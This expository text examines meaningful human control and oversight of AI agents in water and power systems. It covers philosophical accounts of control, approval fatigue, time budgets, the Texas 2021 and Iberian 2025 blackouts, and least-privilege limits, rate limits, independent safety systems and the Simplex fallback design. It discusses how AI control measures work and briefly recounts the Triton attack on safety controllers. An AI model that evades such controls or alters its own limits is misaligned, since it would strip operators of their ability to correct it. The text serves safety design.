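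Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person must understand both what a system can do and their own responsibility for its use. They imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group satisfies the tracing condition, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though nobody intends to misuse it.

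Both conditions are necessary, but they do not ensure good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it, which is part of why she is guilty. People who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it. A grid company may think a relay should protect an expensive transformer whatever the consequences, while a hospital on the same line thinks the relay should keep the power on a little longer. The theory does not specify which reasons are relevant, so somebody has to decide.

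To make the theory more useful to engineers, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that a system of people and AI should have. The examples in the last column apply these properties to the dosing of drinking water.

| Property | Requirement | Example for a dosing agent |
|---|---|---|
| A moral operating domain | People define the situations in which the system can work and those in which it ought to, and the agent stays within them | The agent handles ordinary changes in the river and leaves suspected contamination to people |
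| Compatible representations | People and the agent have matching models of the task, their roles and each other's limits | The operator knows whether she or the agent is controlling the pump |
| Ability and authority | People have the skill, information, time, tools and permission to act on their responsibility | The operator knows how to change the dose and may do so |
| Links between human decisions and the agent's actions | Decision-makers know their responsibility beforehand, and others can later find the decisions that led to an outcome | A record names the engineer who approved the dose limits and gives her reasons |

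The third property implies that people should be responsible only for what they have the authority to do, and should have authority only over what they are able to do. For example, a driver may have final authority over an automated car, but if she has lost track of the road, she is no longer able to exercise that authority.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary, but not sufficient even together. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Designers can use the properties to improve a system, but a regulator deciding whether to approve it would still need a threshold.

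### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take a more practical approach in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power:** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", because it seems to offer a choice but does nothing.
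- **Epistemic access:** She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- **Self-control:** She can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. A worker who hits the stop button by reflex still has self-control.
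- **Fitting intentions:** She wants to reduce the risk, and gives proper weight to other people's interests.

In this theory, the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) make a person morally responsible, and the fourth also makes her effective. An operator who meets the first three can still deliberately let a pump fail. She is then fully responsible for the failure, but her oversight is not effective.

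An employer can weaken these conditions by accident. Suppose an operator must write a report when she overrides an agent, but not when she agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues warn that she may let the agent's action stand if she thinks she could not justify an override well. Time pressure can leave her with too little knowledge of the situation, or even remove her causal power if the option to intervene disappears before she can act.

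Better jobs can help people oversee AI more effectively. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links overseers' self-control to stimulating work and autonomy, and their knowledge to the chance to master the job. It also notes that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions from overseeing a system badly.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess an entire system of people and machines, including people who finished their part years ago, while Sterz and colleagues assess one person in a particular role. Neither group applied its conditions to power or water networks, so the verdicts on the four cases below are inferences from their definitions.

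### A relay with no one present

A fault occurs at night, and a protective relay opens a circuit breaker at an unstaffed substation. People can have meaningful control over this action under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. The relay tracks people's reasons if it opens the breaker at a dangerous current and leaves it closed at a harmless one. It cannot detect whether the line supplies a hospital, but the engineer who chose the setting could find out and may have arranged a second supply. The action also traces back to her if she understood the relay and accepted responsibility for the setting.

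The engineer who chose a setting may have since retired, leaving no record of her reasons. She can still count under the tracing condition, which includes people in the system's design history. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want others to be able to find the decision behind the action, which they acknowledge may be a more demanding form of tracing than the original. The stricter version is more useful for equipment that stays in service longer than its engineers do, because the next engineer cannot safely change a setting without knowing why it was chosen.

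Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, nobody effectively oversees the relay's action while it happens, because no one present has the knowledge or power to affect it. However, their definition of oversight includes adjusting a system's parameters to improve its results, so an engineer who studies past faults and corrects the setting can effectively oversee the relay, though not its action that night. The two accounts conflict on that single event but could be consistent on how the company manages the relay over several years.

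### An operator who approves everything unread

When an agent asks for permission before each action, an operator can get into the habit of clicking "approve" without reading the request. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe this as approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

The operator has causal power, because the agent would stop if she refused, but she lacks epistemic access, because she does not know what she is approving. Sterz and colleagues would look for the cause in their other conditions for effective oversight. If she is too tired to concentrate, she lacks self-control, and if she no longer cares, she lacks fitting intentions. Her oversight is ineffective either way, but knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy. A tired operator needs rest or fewer prompts, while an indifferent one may need a different job.

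Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that a person has control just because she is in the loop. Their test is whether the outcome would change if the reasons for acting changed. An operator who approves every request would let the agent open a valve that would contaminate a clean main, so her approval does not help the system respond to any reason.

The system as a whole might still pass if engineers had built in limits that prevent any dangerous valve movement. It would then track the engineers' reasons, and the approvals would be a harmless formality. It fails if the engineers left out those limits because they expected the operator to catch mistakes, while she assumed the engineers had made the agent safe.

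The accounts also differ on blame. Sterz and colleagues define responsibility as requiring sufficient knowledge, so on a literal reading, an operator could escape responsibility by never reading the requests. The drunk driver example suggests instead that an operator is responsible for her ignorance if she could have read the requests and chose not to, but much less so if the company sent her more than anyone could read.

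### A dosing agent within limits

Engineers set a minimum and maximum dose for the coagulant pump, and an agent adjusts the dose within that range without anyone approving each change.

Setting parameters alone would not meet Article 36's standard for weapons. That standard makes sense for weapons because an attack deliberately causes harm, and the law requires people to judge each attack in its circumstances. At a waterworks, the main dangers are already known and recur every day, and most of them can be measured, so engineers can make more of the necessary judgements beforehand.

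Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control from a distance, and well before an action happens. The dosing agent can meet their conditions, but dose limits alone are not enough. A maximum dose reflects the engineers' reason for preventing an overdose, but not their reason for matching the dose to the water, for example after a flood. For the agent to track that reason as well, the engineers need independent measurements of the treated water, and could make the agent hand over control when the river is unlike anything in its training data. At least one engineer must also understand how the agent might fail within the limits, and accept responsibility for letting it run.

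Limits can also be too narrow. If a safety layer in regular service blocked sensible adjustments, as Joo and Kim's did in their test, its limits would not track what the engineers wanted.

For Sterz and colleagues, meaningful control depends on whether somebody is supervising the agent. An operator who monitors the quality of the treated water, understands the readings and can take over the pump may be an effective overseer without approving any doses. If nobody checks until the monthly review, the engineers can correct the limits only for the following month.

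### An operator with no working override

An operator who notices that a pump is running dangerously fast and knows what to do still can't stop it if the stop button isn't connected to anything.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the operator's oversight is ineffective because she lacks causal power, even though she has knowledge, self-control and good intentions. They also conclude that she is not morally responsible for failing to stop the pump. In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' terms, if the company blamed her, her responsibility would exceed her authority and ability, and she would be a scapegoat.

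Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reach the same result by different reasoning. The pump is not responding to anyone's reasons, so tracking has failed. They would then look at earlier actions to find who is responsible. In discussing aircraft, they argue that pilots have a duty to check, or have others check, that their equipment will let them do what they ought to do. Similarly, if the operator could have tested the button at the start of her shift but did not, she bears some responsibility for being trapped. If the company hid the defect or gave her no way to test for it, the responsibility lies with the people who designed, installed or maintained the button.

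People can still have control over a system that its operator cannot override. Flight-control systems can block commands that would take an aircraft outside its safe range, and an engineer may likewise prevent an operator from switching off a vital protection. In these cases the system responds to the designers' reasons, even against the operator's wishes. But if the operator cannot switch off a protection, the company should not list the operator as a safeguard against it going wrong.

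Losing the power to act may also affect how people see their role. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and thought they had contributed less to the crash. These feelings in a simulated task do not establish who is actually responsible, but they suggest that an employer who removes a person's choices may also weaken that person's sense of ownership.

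| Case | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relay with no one present | Controlled, if the setting reflects the right reasons and traces to someone who understood it | No effective oversight of the single action; possible oversight of the settings over time |
| Every request approved unread | The approval adds no control; the system passes only if its designers made it safe without her | Ineffective, because the operator lacks knowledge and perhaps self-control or fitting intentions |
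| Dosing within limits | Controlled, if the limits and measurements cover the relevant dangers and someone understands what remains | Effective only if a person supervises the results and can intervene in time |
| Fault understood, no working override | Not controlled during the fault; responsibility may trace to an earlier decision | Ineffective, because the operator lacks causal power |

The accounts disagree mainly about decisions that people make in advance. Tracking and tracing suit automatic actions, including those too fast for anyone to approve. But they are easier to abuse, because a company can nearly always find an engineer who was in a position to understand the system. Sterz and colleagues' conditions are easier to check and suit any point where a safety plan relies on somebody to notice or stop something. A company using both automatic and human safeguards should apply both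 tests and not use a well-designed relay to excuse an approval step that does nothing.

### Green's objection

The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that requirements for human oversight protect people at all. Green (2021) collected 41 policy documents from around the world for *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most research finds people unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies can therefore make matters worse.

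Suppose a government wants to use an algorithm that critics consider inaccurate or unfair. It promises that an official will review every decision. The promise seems to answer the critics, so the government goes ahead even though the official cannot reliably find the errors. When someone suffers harm, the government and the supplier can blame the official. They can also praise the algorithm for outperforming people while defending it by saying that people check its work.

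Green's example is the arrest of an innocent Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system falsely matched him. The companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies, who had chosen to put such a system into use, more responsible than the officers.

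Green finds a similar problem in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a computer's estimate of whether a defendant would offend again, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the estimate. But a judge has reason to look at the estimate only if it may change the sentence, and in that case somebody has to ensure that it is good enough. The same applies to a utility whose agent proposes switching plans. If dispatchers have to correct the plans often, Green would advise improving the agent or abandoning it, rather than counting the corrections as proof of safety.

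Green's evidence comes largely from courts, policing and welfare, where officials must consider each person's circumstances. Many infrastructure decisions need less discretion, and engineers can measure the results. Green accepts decisions made mainly or entirely by algorithms where discretion matters little and thorough testing shows the algorithm to be trustworthy. He adds that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. A protective relay fits this description well, but deciding which district should lose power in a shortage doesn't, because it requires weighing different people's needs.

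Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the mixed evidence but warn against rejecting oversight before defining what would make it effective. Their conditions help expose sham oversight, such as that of an operator who reads nothing. But meeting those conditions does not resolve Green's further point that even excellent oversight may make a system that should not exist look respectable. For example, if it is wrong to cut off poor families' water, it is still wrong when people carefully check the agent that selects the families.

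### Does control belong to the whole organisation?

Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a decision. One reply is that this leaves out the designers, engineers, managers and maintenance crews who also exercise control on an infrastructure network, so the weakness of one person at a screen need not make oversight fail. In 2016, Article 36 similarly described human control as part of a wider system. Mitchell and colleagues want developers, the organisations that deploy agents, and users to share the work of oversight, and complain that almost all of it currently falls on users.

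The reply explains why people can control the relay and the dosing agent without watching every action, but it helps much less with the other two cases. A safety committee, a written policy and a complete log of approvals do not ensure that the operator reads the requests. An engineer elsewhere who can cut the power to the runaway pump helps only if the operator can reach him in time. One person can know about the problem while another has the power to stop it, provided that they can act together before the harm occurs.

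Dividing responsibility is more dangerous. For example, a supplier's developers may know they never trained the dosing model on floodwater, while the manager who accepts responsibility for the system at the water company has read only the sales material. An engineer sets the limits from the supplier's summary, and the operator assumes that the engineer has tested everything. Together, they have all the knowledge they need, but none of them both understands the danger and feels responsible for it. The organisation therefore does not have meaningful control under the tracing condition.

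When several people contribute to a decision, it becomes less clear who is responsible for it, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the problem of many hands. AI agents may make this problem worse because separate companies often supply the model, build the agent and deploy it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that requiring suppliers to disclose information does not adequately solve this fragmentation of responsibility.

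A company's assurance that "the organisation is in control" can be as empty as "a human is in the loop". To make it meaningful, the company would have to name, for each kind of action, someone who understands how the system could fail and accepts responsibility for letting it act. It would also have to name whoever can stop the action, if anyone can, and show that this person would learn of the danger in time.

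Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should justify that use in writing and test whether people can oversee the algorithm as planned. The tests would start with ordinary volunteers in a laboratory and move on to the professionals who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Once the algorithm was in use, the agency would keep monitoring how people worked with it.

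A water company could adapt this procedure by mixing some dangerous doses into its dosing agent's recommendations on a simulator, before the agent goes live, and counting how many the operators catch. If they miss most of them, the company has to change the agent, the limits or the operators' job, and until then it should not count their approval as a safeguard. A regulator might have to review the results in confidence, since they could reveal weaknesses to an attacker.

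## How can people control actions that are too fast for them?

An operator who can recognise a dangerous dose on a simulator also needs enough time to stop it on a live network. Some failures give people a day to respond, and others less than a tenth of a second. Where people are too slow, they can decide in advance what a machine should do. Power companies have worked this way for decades, mostly without AI, with both successes and serious failures.

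### How fast harm develops

When a tree falls across a high-voltage line, a protective relay and its circuit breaker usually cut the current within about a tenth of a second. A person takes roughly twice as long just to react to a light.

Grid frequency problems develop over seconds or minutes. Alternating current completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe, and large conventional generators turn in step with it. If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic controls on the generators respond within seconds, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an official inquiry led by the US energy regulator (FERC) and the grid reliability body (NERC). If the frequency falls slowly, control-room staff may have minutes to respond.

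An overloaded power line heats up gradually, so operators often have minutes to relieve it too. During the same storm, the grid operator MISO declared an emergency over lines in eastern Texas at 4:40 one morning and ordered utilities to disconnect 500 megawatts (MW) of demand at 4:55. It had less time the next day, when it declared an emergency at 6:00 a.m. because losing one 345-kilovolt line could destabilise the wider grid, and that line failed ten minutes later. At 6:05, MISO ordered some customers cut off, but it did not start reducing the power flowing across its network to a neighbouring grid until 6:45.

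Water usually moves through a supply system slowly enough to give people hours to correct a dangerous change. In February 2021, an operator in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used in treatment, jump from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. He changed it back at once. The county sheriff blamed an intruder, which the FBI was later unable to confirm, and said the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach customers. Such a delay helps only if a person or an instrument notices the change.

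Routing errors can spread across the internet in minutes, because networks continually exchange information about which addresses they can reach. In October 2021, a maintenance command at Facebook disconnected the company's data centres from one another. Facebook's routes soon disappeared from the internet, and its services were down for about six hours.

Intruders may also move quickly. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time from an attacker's first access to one computer until they move to another. In 2024 it averaged 48 minutes for criminal intrusions, and the fastest took 51 seconds. Breakout time shows how long defenders have to contain an attack. The attacker may need much longer to cause physical harm, for example by opening a valve.

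### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the last moment at which a person's action can still prevent harm. A person is a useful safeguard only if five stages fit within it:

detection + notification + understanding + decision + execution < time budget

Detection ends when an instrument registers the problem, and notification ends when an operator notices the alarm. The operator then has to work out what is wrong and choose a response. Execution lasts until the response takes effect on the equipment, which may be long after the operator sends the command.

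A company should test this calculation with a slow response and a fast failure. If operators take five minutes on average but fifteen on a busy night, a ten-minute window is too short on the nights when they are most likely to need it.

Any of the five stages can use up the available time. Facebook's engineers knew almost immediately that something was wrong, but the failure had also cut off the tools they would normally have used to fix it. They had to send people to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down.

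AI can shorten some of these stages. The dispatch agent in Xiong'an can draft a restoration plan within a minute, but the dispatcher still needs time to read it, and the switches move no faster. An agent can also waste time by trying several remedies before it alerts anybody. CISA and its partners advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

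### Texas, February 2021

FERC and NERC's minute-by-minute account of the Texas emergency, which did not involve AI, shows how the time was spent. Extreme cold had frozen equipment at power stations and reduced their gas supply, while people turned up their heating. ERCOT could import at most 1,220 MW from neighbouring grids, so it had to reduce demand to match its remaining generation.

ERCOT had decided beforehand what level of reserve would trigger each emergency step. The reserve is the capacity available to respond quickly to a fall in frequency. If the reserve fell below 2,300 MW, operators could call on customers who had agreed to reduce their use in an emergency. Below 1,430 MW, they could order utilities to disconnect customers who had made no such agreement. On the night of 14 February, they issued their first warning about reserves at 11:32 p.m. and reached the last step at 1:20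 a.m.

| Time on 15 February | Frequency | Total cuts ordered so far | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW | First compulsory cuts |
| 1:26 | 60.001 Hz | 1,000 MW | Frequency briefly recovers |
| 1:45 | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW | More generators fail |
| 1:50 | 59.496 Hz | 5,000 MW | Frequency keeps falling |
| 1:51 | Below 59.4 Hz | 5,000 MW | Nine-minute timers start on generators |
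| 1:54 | 59.304 Hz | 5,000 MW | Lowest point |
| 1:55 | 59.401 Hz | 8,500 MW | Frequency rises above the timers' threshold |
| 2:00 | Rising | 10,500 MW | Last order in this sequence |
| 2:02 | Above 60 Hz | 10,500 MW | Earlier cuts still taking effect |

The ERCOT grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Many generators had relays that would disconnect them after nine minutes below that frequency, since running too slowly can damage a turbine. If that had happened, the grid would have lost about 17,000 MW of generation and could have blacked out entirely.

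The operators had this margin because they had started cutting demand half an hour before the timers began. Their orders took time to carry out. Between 1:45 and 1:55, ERCOT's total load fell by only about 1,100 MW, although its operators had ordered 4,000 MW of new cuts by 1:50. Load was still falling at 2:09. If the operators had waited for the frequency to cross 59.4 Hz before ordering the first cuts, just carrying them out might have taken most of the nine minutes.

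The grid was also becoming more fragile. FERC and NERC compared the effects of two small generators that failed two minutes apart. For each megawatt lost, the frequency fell about 1.7 times as fast after the second failure, because the remaining generators had little spare capacity. A time budget calculated for a healthy grid would therefore have overstated how long the operators had to act.

ERCOT's operators prevented a complete collapse, but by that evening they had disconnected 20,000 MW of demand. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during the storm, some for up to four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

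### Under-frequency load shedding

Texas also had an automatic defence in case the frequency fell too fast for the operators. Under-frequency load shedding disconnects some customers to stop the decline. It works as follows:

1. Engineers simulate the sudden loss of large power stations. They choose the frequencies at which to disconnect customers and how much demand to remove at each one. The first block in Texas was 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz.
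2. Utilities choose which feeders belong to each block. In Texas, they had to reserve at least 25% of demand for automatic shedding, without counting critical customers such as hospitals and police stations.
3. Technicians set a relay for each feeder or group of feeders. The relay measures the frequency itself and needs no message from the control room.
4. If the frequency falls to the relay's setting, the relay opens the circuit breaker, typically in well under a second.
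5. If the frequency keeps falling, relays with lower settings disconnect more blocks.
6. Operators reconnect the customers when there is enough generation to supply them.

People make the important choices here, including who loses power, and the relay only carries them out quickly. When the frequency was at its lowest that night, the first block would have been about 3,100 MW, close to the amount the operators ordered cut at 1:50, but the relays would have removed it almost at once. The recorded frequency actually stopped falling just above 59.3 Hz, and a few relays close to their setting disconnected about 276 MW.

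Operators still had good reasons to act before the relays did. FERC and NERC warn that if the relays had suddenly cut a full block of load, the frequency could have overshot or the voltage could have risen in some places, causing more generators to trip. They say only a detailed simulation could show how far a blackout would then have spread. Operators can cut smaller amounts and, when conditions allow, rotate the cuts among districts.

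However, manual cuts can weaken the automatic defence. Some large customers had equipment that would disconnect them at 59.7 Hz. Operators had started calling on these customers to disconnect by 1:11 a.m., so those already disconnected could not help when the frequency fell below that level 40 minutes later. Utilities later had to cut so much demand that they also used some of the circuits reserved for automatic shedding. An agent in a control room could cause the same problem by using up a reserve that a protection system depends on.

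The choice of feeders was also seriously flawed because utilities had not identified many of the gas facilities that supplied power stations, and so cut off some of them. This reduced the fuel available for generating electricity, although FERC and NERC could not establish by how much. The relays and the operators both depended on the existing lists. After the storm, Texas required a map of the electricity supply chain, updated yearly, and at least one load-shedding drill every summer and every winter.

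### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

In Spain and Portugal, the danger was high voltage, and the final collapse was much too fast for operators to respond to. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the grid's equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power and raise the voltage.

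About half an hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. To stop the swings, operators reduced exports to France and, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), switched in 11 transmission lines. These actions calmed the swings but raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

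The voltage began to climb quickly at 12:32. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW within 48 seconds. Many such plants in Spain operated at a fixed power factor, meaning they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they generated, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the ratio of reactive to useful power is about 0.2 at a power factor of 0.98. At that ratio, a 500 MW reduction in output cut the absorption of reactive power by about 100 megavars, just when the grid needed more absorption.

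ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the official European investigation, gives the times of what followed. At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection on a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in several provinces immediately after. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the next one. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal started to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first large disconnection, they had lost their alternating-current links to France and Morocco. The last link, a direct-current line to France, failed three seconds later, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

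About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, but operators had to connect the rest by hand and could not do so in time. Albustami and Taha cite the investigators' conclusion that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that responds automatically to voltage, such as suitable generators and power electronics, could have limited the voltage rise in that time.

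Automatic load shedding operated but could not stop the collapse. It responds to low frequency, but the generators were disconnecting because of high voltage. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further, because lines that carry less current absorb less reactive power. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that its defence systems activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind.

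EPRG (2026), an energy policy research group at Cambridge, argues that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. It attributes the slow response partly to the manual reactors and partly to transformers that engineers design to wait before adjusting the voltage, so that they don't move unnecessarily. It also blames conventional power stations that gave less voltage support than the rules required and faced no penalty for it. People had made all of these decisions long before the last minute and could have made them differently.

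ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) recommends automatic reactors, generators that respond to the voltage, and defence plans that cover rapid voltage changes, and says the technology for these already exists. The investigators' simulations showed that Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step even with more heavy spinning machines to slow the fall in frequency.

Operators might also gain time if software warned them of weaknesses before anything failed. Albustami and Taha developed software that predicts whether a possible event, such as the loss of a plant, would push the voltage at other plants beyond their protection settings. If so, it looks for the cheapest fast response that would prevent the next disconnection. In simulations on five test grids, it flagged every event that caused a second plant to trip within the period it examined. The simulation on the largest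 grid, which had 2,000 connection points, reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. The software has not been proven in a control room.

### Limits on an agent

Engineers can limit what an AI agent can do by making similar decisions in advance. They start with least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access it needs for its task. An agent that manages pressure in one water main might have permission to change one set point, but not to alter the alarms, its own limits or the pumps in another district. These restrictions have to be built into the control system, because an instruction in the agent's prompt is easier to misread, forget or bypass.

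CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the operational network to an AI system without giving the system a permanent way back in. This suits an agent that only advises, but an agent that changes set points needs some way in. The company could guard that access with a separate safety layer like the one in Joo and Kim's experiment.

Such a layer can also enforce a rate limit, which gives people time to react. If the process can move a distance *m* before causing harm, and an operator needs a time *T* to notice and correct a mistake, the agent's maximum rate of change *r* should satisfy

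*r* < *m* / *T*

Suppose a water main normally runs at 4 bar and can safely take 6, and an operator needs 20 minutes to correct a bad command. The margin is 2 bar, so the agent should raise the pressure by less than 0.1 bar a minute. It also needs a limit on the total change, or it could slowly raise the pressure to a dangerous level without anyone noticing. The rate limit does not protect against a burst pipe or a failed pump, which can change the pressure much faster than the agent is allowed to.

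Agents that each stay within their own limits can still cause too large a change together. For example, 200 agents that may each shift 1 MW of demand at a time can change the load on the grid by 200 MW if they all react to the same price at once. The company or the grid operator therefore also needs to limit their combined action.

### Safety instrumented systems

Where a mistake could injure people, industrial plants often have a safety instrumented system. Its sensor, logic and valve or switch are separate from the equipment that normally controls the process. If a measurement passes a fixed limit, the system brings the process to a safe state. In a chlorine dosing room, for example, it might close the supply valve when it detects a leak, regardless of the dosing controller's commands.

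Engineers rate each safety function by how likely it is to fail when needed. At the lowest level in common use, it must fail less than once in every 10 demands on average, and at the next level less than once in 100. These figures depend on regular testing, because a valve that has not moved for years may stick. They also depend on the safety system being independent of the agent. If the two share a level sensor, one broken sensor can make both fail. An agent should have no permission to change the safety system, and ideally no connection through which it could.

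Attackers can compromise even a separate safety system. In 2017, malware now known as Triton reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the plant down, which exposed the intrusion, but the attackers had already gained access to the equipment meant to protect the plant if everything else failed.

International technical guidance also supports this separation. Sharma and Pursiainen point to an ISO report that discusses putting non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. The main advantage is that engineers can test a simple limit thoroughly even if they cannot predict everything the agent will do.

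### The Simplex design

A safety instrumented system often stops the process, but a water network or a power grid has to keep running. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, offers a way to use a complex controller without relying on it for safety. It has three parts:

- **A complex controller**, which performs well but which engineers cannot fully verify. Here this is the AI agent.
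- **A simple controller**, which may be less efficient but which engineers understand and have tested thoroughly.
- **A decision module**, which watches the process and transfers control to the simple controller when necessary.

The decision module must switch to the simple controller before the process becomes unsafe, because that controller needs time to correct the process. Engineers therefore calculate the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the simple controller could take over and keep the process within its safety limits from then on. The calculation must include the equipment's physical limits and the worst disturbances the engineers have decided to allow for.

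Let *S* be the set of safe states. A state *x* belongs to the recoverable set *R* if the simple controller, starting from *x*, keeps the process in *S* at all later times for every allowed disturbance. *R* is usually smaller than *S*. For example, a car travelling at motorway speed ten metres from a wall is in *S* because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside *R* because its driver can no longer stop in time.

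The agent can take any action that leaves the process in *R* at the next check. Engineers don't need to trust the agent's reasoning, but they must trust the simple controller, the decision module and their model of the process.

### A worked example with a water tank

In a simple example, an agent controls the inlet valve of a storage tank with vertical sides and a base of 100 square metres. The tank overflows at a depth of 5 metres, and customers lose pressure if the depth falls below 1 metre. Customers draw between 0 and 5 cubic metres a minute, and the valve can let in up to 10 cubic metres a minute. As the valve closes, the inflow falls by 1 cubic metre a minute every minute, so a fully open valve takes ten minutes to shut.

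If the tank gets too full, the simple controller closes the valve. The engineers assume the worst case, in which nobody is using any water. Suppose the inflow is *q* cubic metres a minute when the valve starts to close. It takes *q* minutes to shut, and the average inflow in that time is *q*/2, so the tank gains *q*²/2 cubic metres. Dividing by the area of the base gives a rise of *q*²/200 metres. The tank can avoid an overflow only if

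depth + *q*²/200 ≤ 5 metres

With the valve fully open, the inflow *q* is 10 cubic metres a minute and the water will rise another 0.5 metres, so the greatest recoverable depth is 4.5 metres. If the inflow is only 4 cubic metres a minute, the water will rise 0.08 metres, and the greatest recoverable depth is 4.92 metres. The recoverable set therefore depends on the position of the valve as well as the depth.

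When the water is at 4.8 metres and the valve is fully open, the tank is still within its safety limits, but it is too late to prevent an overflow by closing the valve. Another 50 cubic metres will come in before the flow stops, and the tank has room for only 20. If no one is drawing water, 30 cubic metres will spill.

The decision module has to allow for delays and sensor error. Suppose it checks the tank once a minute, the water can rise 0.1 metres between checks, and the sensor may read 0.05 metres too low. When the valve is fully open, the module must switch to the simple controller at a reading of 4.35 metres. Engineers could use that threshold for every valve position, which would be simpler to test but would sometimes interrupt the agent unnecessarily.

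An operator needs an earlier warning. If she takes ten minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and send a command, the water may rise a metre, so the alarm must sound at 3.35 metres for her to act before the simple controller does. Without the simple controller, the company would have to keep the tank much emptier or accept a greater risk of overflow.

Once the valve is closed, the highest demand, 5 cubic metres a minute, would lower the water from 4.5 metres to 1 metre in 70 minutes. The simple controller must therefore open the valve again before the tank gets too low. The inflow takes five minutes to catch up with that demand, and the tank loses 12.5 cubic metres, or 0.125 metres of depth, in that time. With the same allowances for the sensor and the one-minute check, the controller must start opening the valve at a reading of about 1.23 metres. The company also needs rules for when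 the agent gets control back.

### When advance decisions fail

The guarantee in the tank example holds only if the engineers' model is accurate. If debris slowed the valve so that it took 15 minutes to close, 75 cubic metres would enter after the switch instead of 50. The water could reach 5.25 metres even though the decision module had followed its rule. Engineers can reduce this risk by timing the valve regularly and leaving a larger margin, but a larger margin leaves the agent less of the tank to use.

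A failed sensor can be worse, because every part of the system may rely on its reading. If the level reading sticks at 3 metres, the agent may keep filling the tank while the decision module detects nothing wrong. A second sensor of a different kind would help, as would a rule that transfers control when water is flowing in but the reported depth does not change. ERCOT had a related problem in 2021. It later found that some companies had not promptly updated the figures for their generators' reserves, so its operators may have had fewer reserves than their screens showed.

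A working sensor may also be in the wrong place. When the first large group of plants disconnected near Granada, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid was 417.9 kilovolts, below the usual European maximum of 420. Protection systems at some Spanish plants measured the voltage on their own side of a transformer, where it could be higher. Grid operators could also see little of what small rooftop solar systems were doing, and many of these switched themselves off as the voltage rose. One lesson in the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* is the importance of knowing what such small generators are doing.

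Engineers cannot set limits for dangers they have not imagined. Europe had never had a blackout caused by cascading high voltages before, and its defence plans mainly addressed falling frequency. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI has a similar weakness in a crisis, because events may go beyond its training data or its designers' assumptions. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a partial remedy from vehicle safety standards, which is to define the conditions in which a system may operate, detect when it has left them, and then switch to a safe fallback. A dosing agent that hands over in unfamiliar river conditions would follow this rule but still miss a new danger that its sensors cannot detect, such as a chemical nobody measures.

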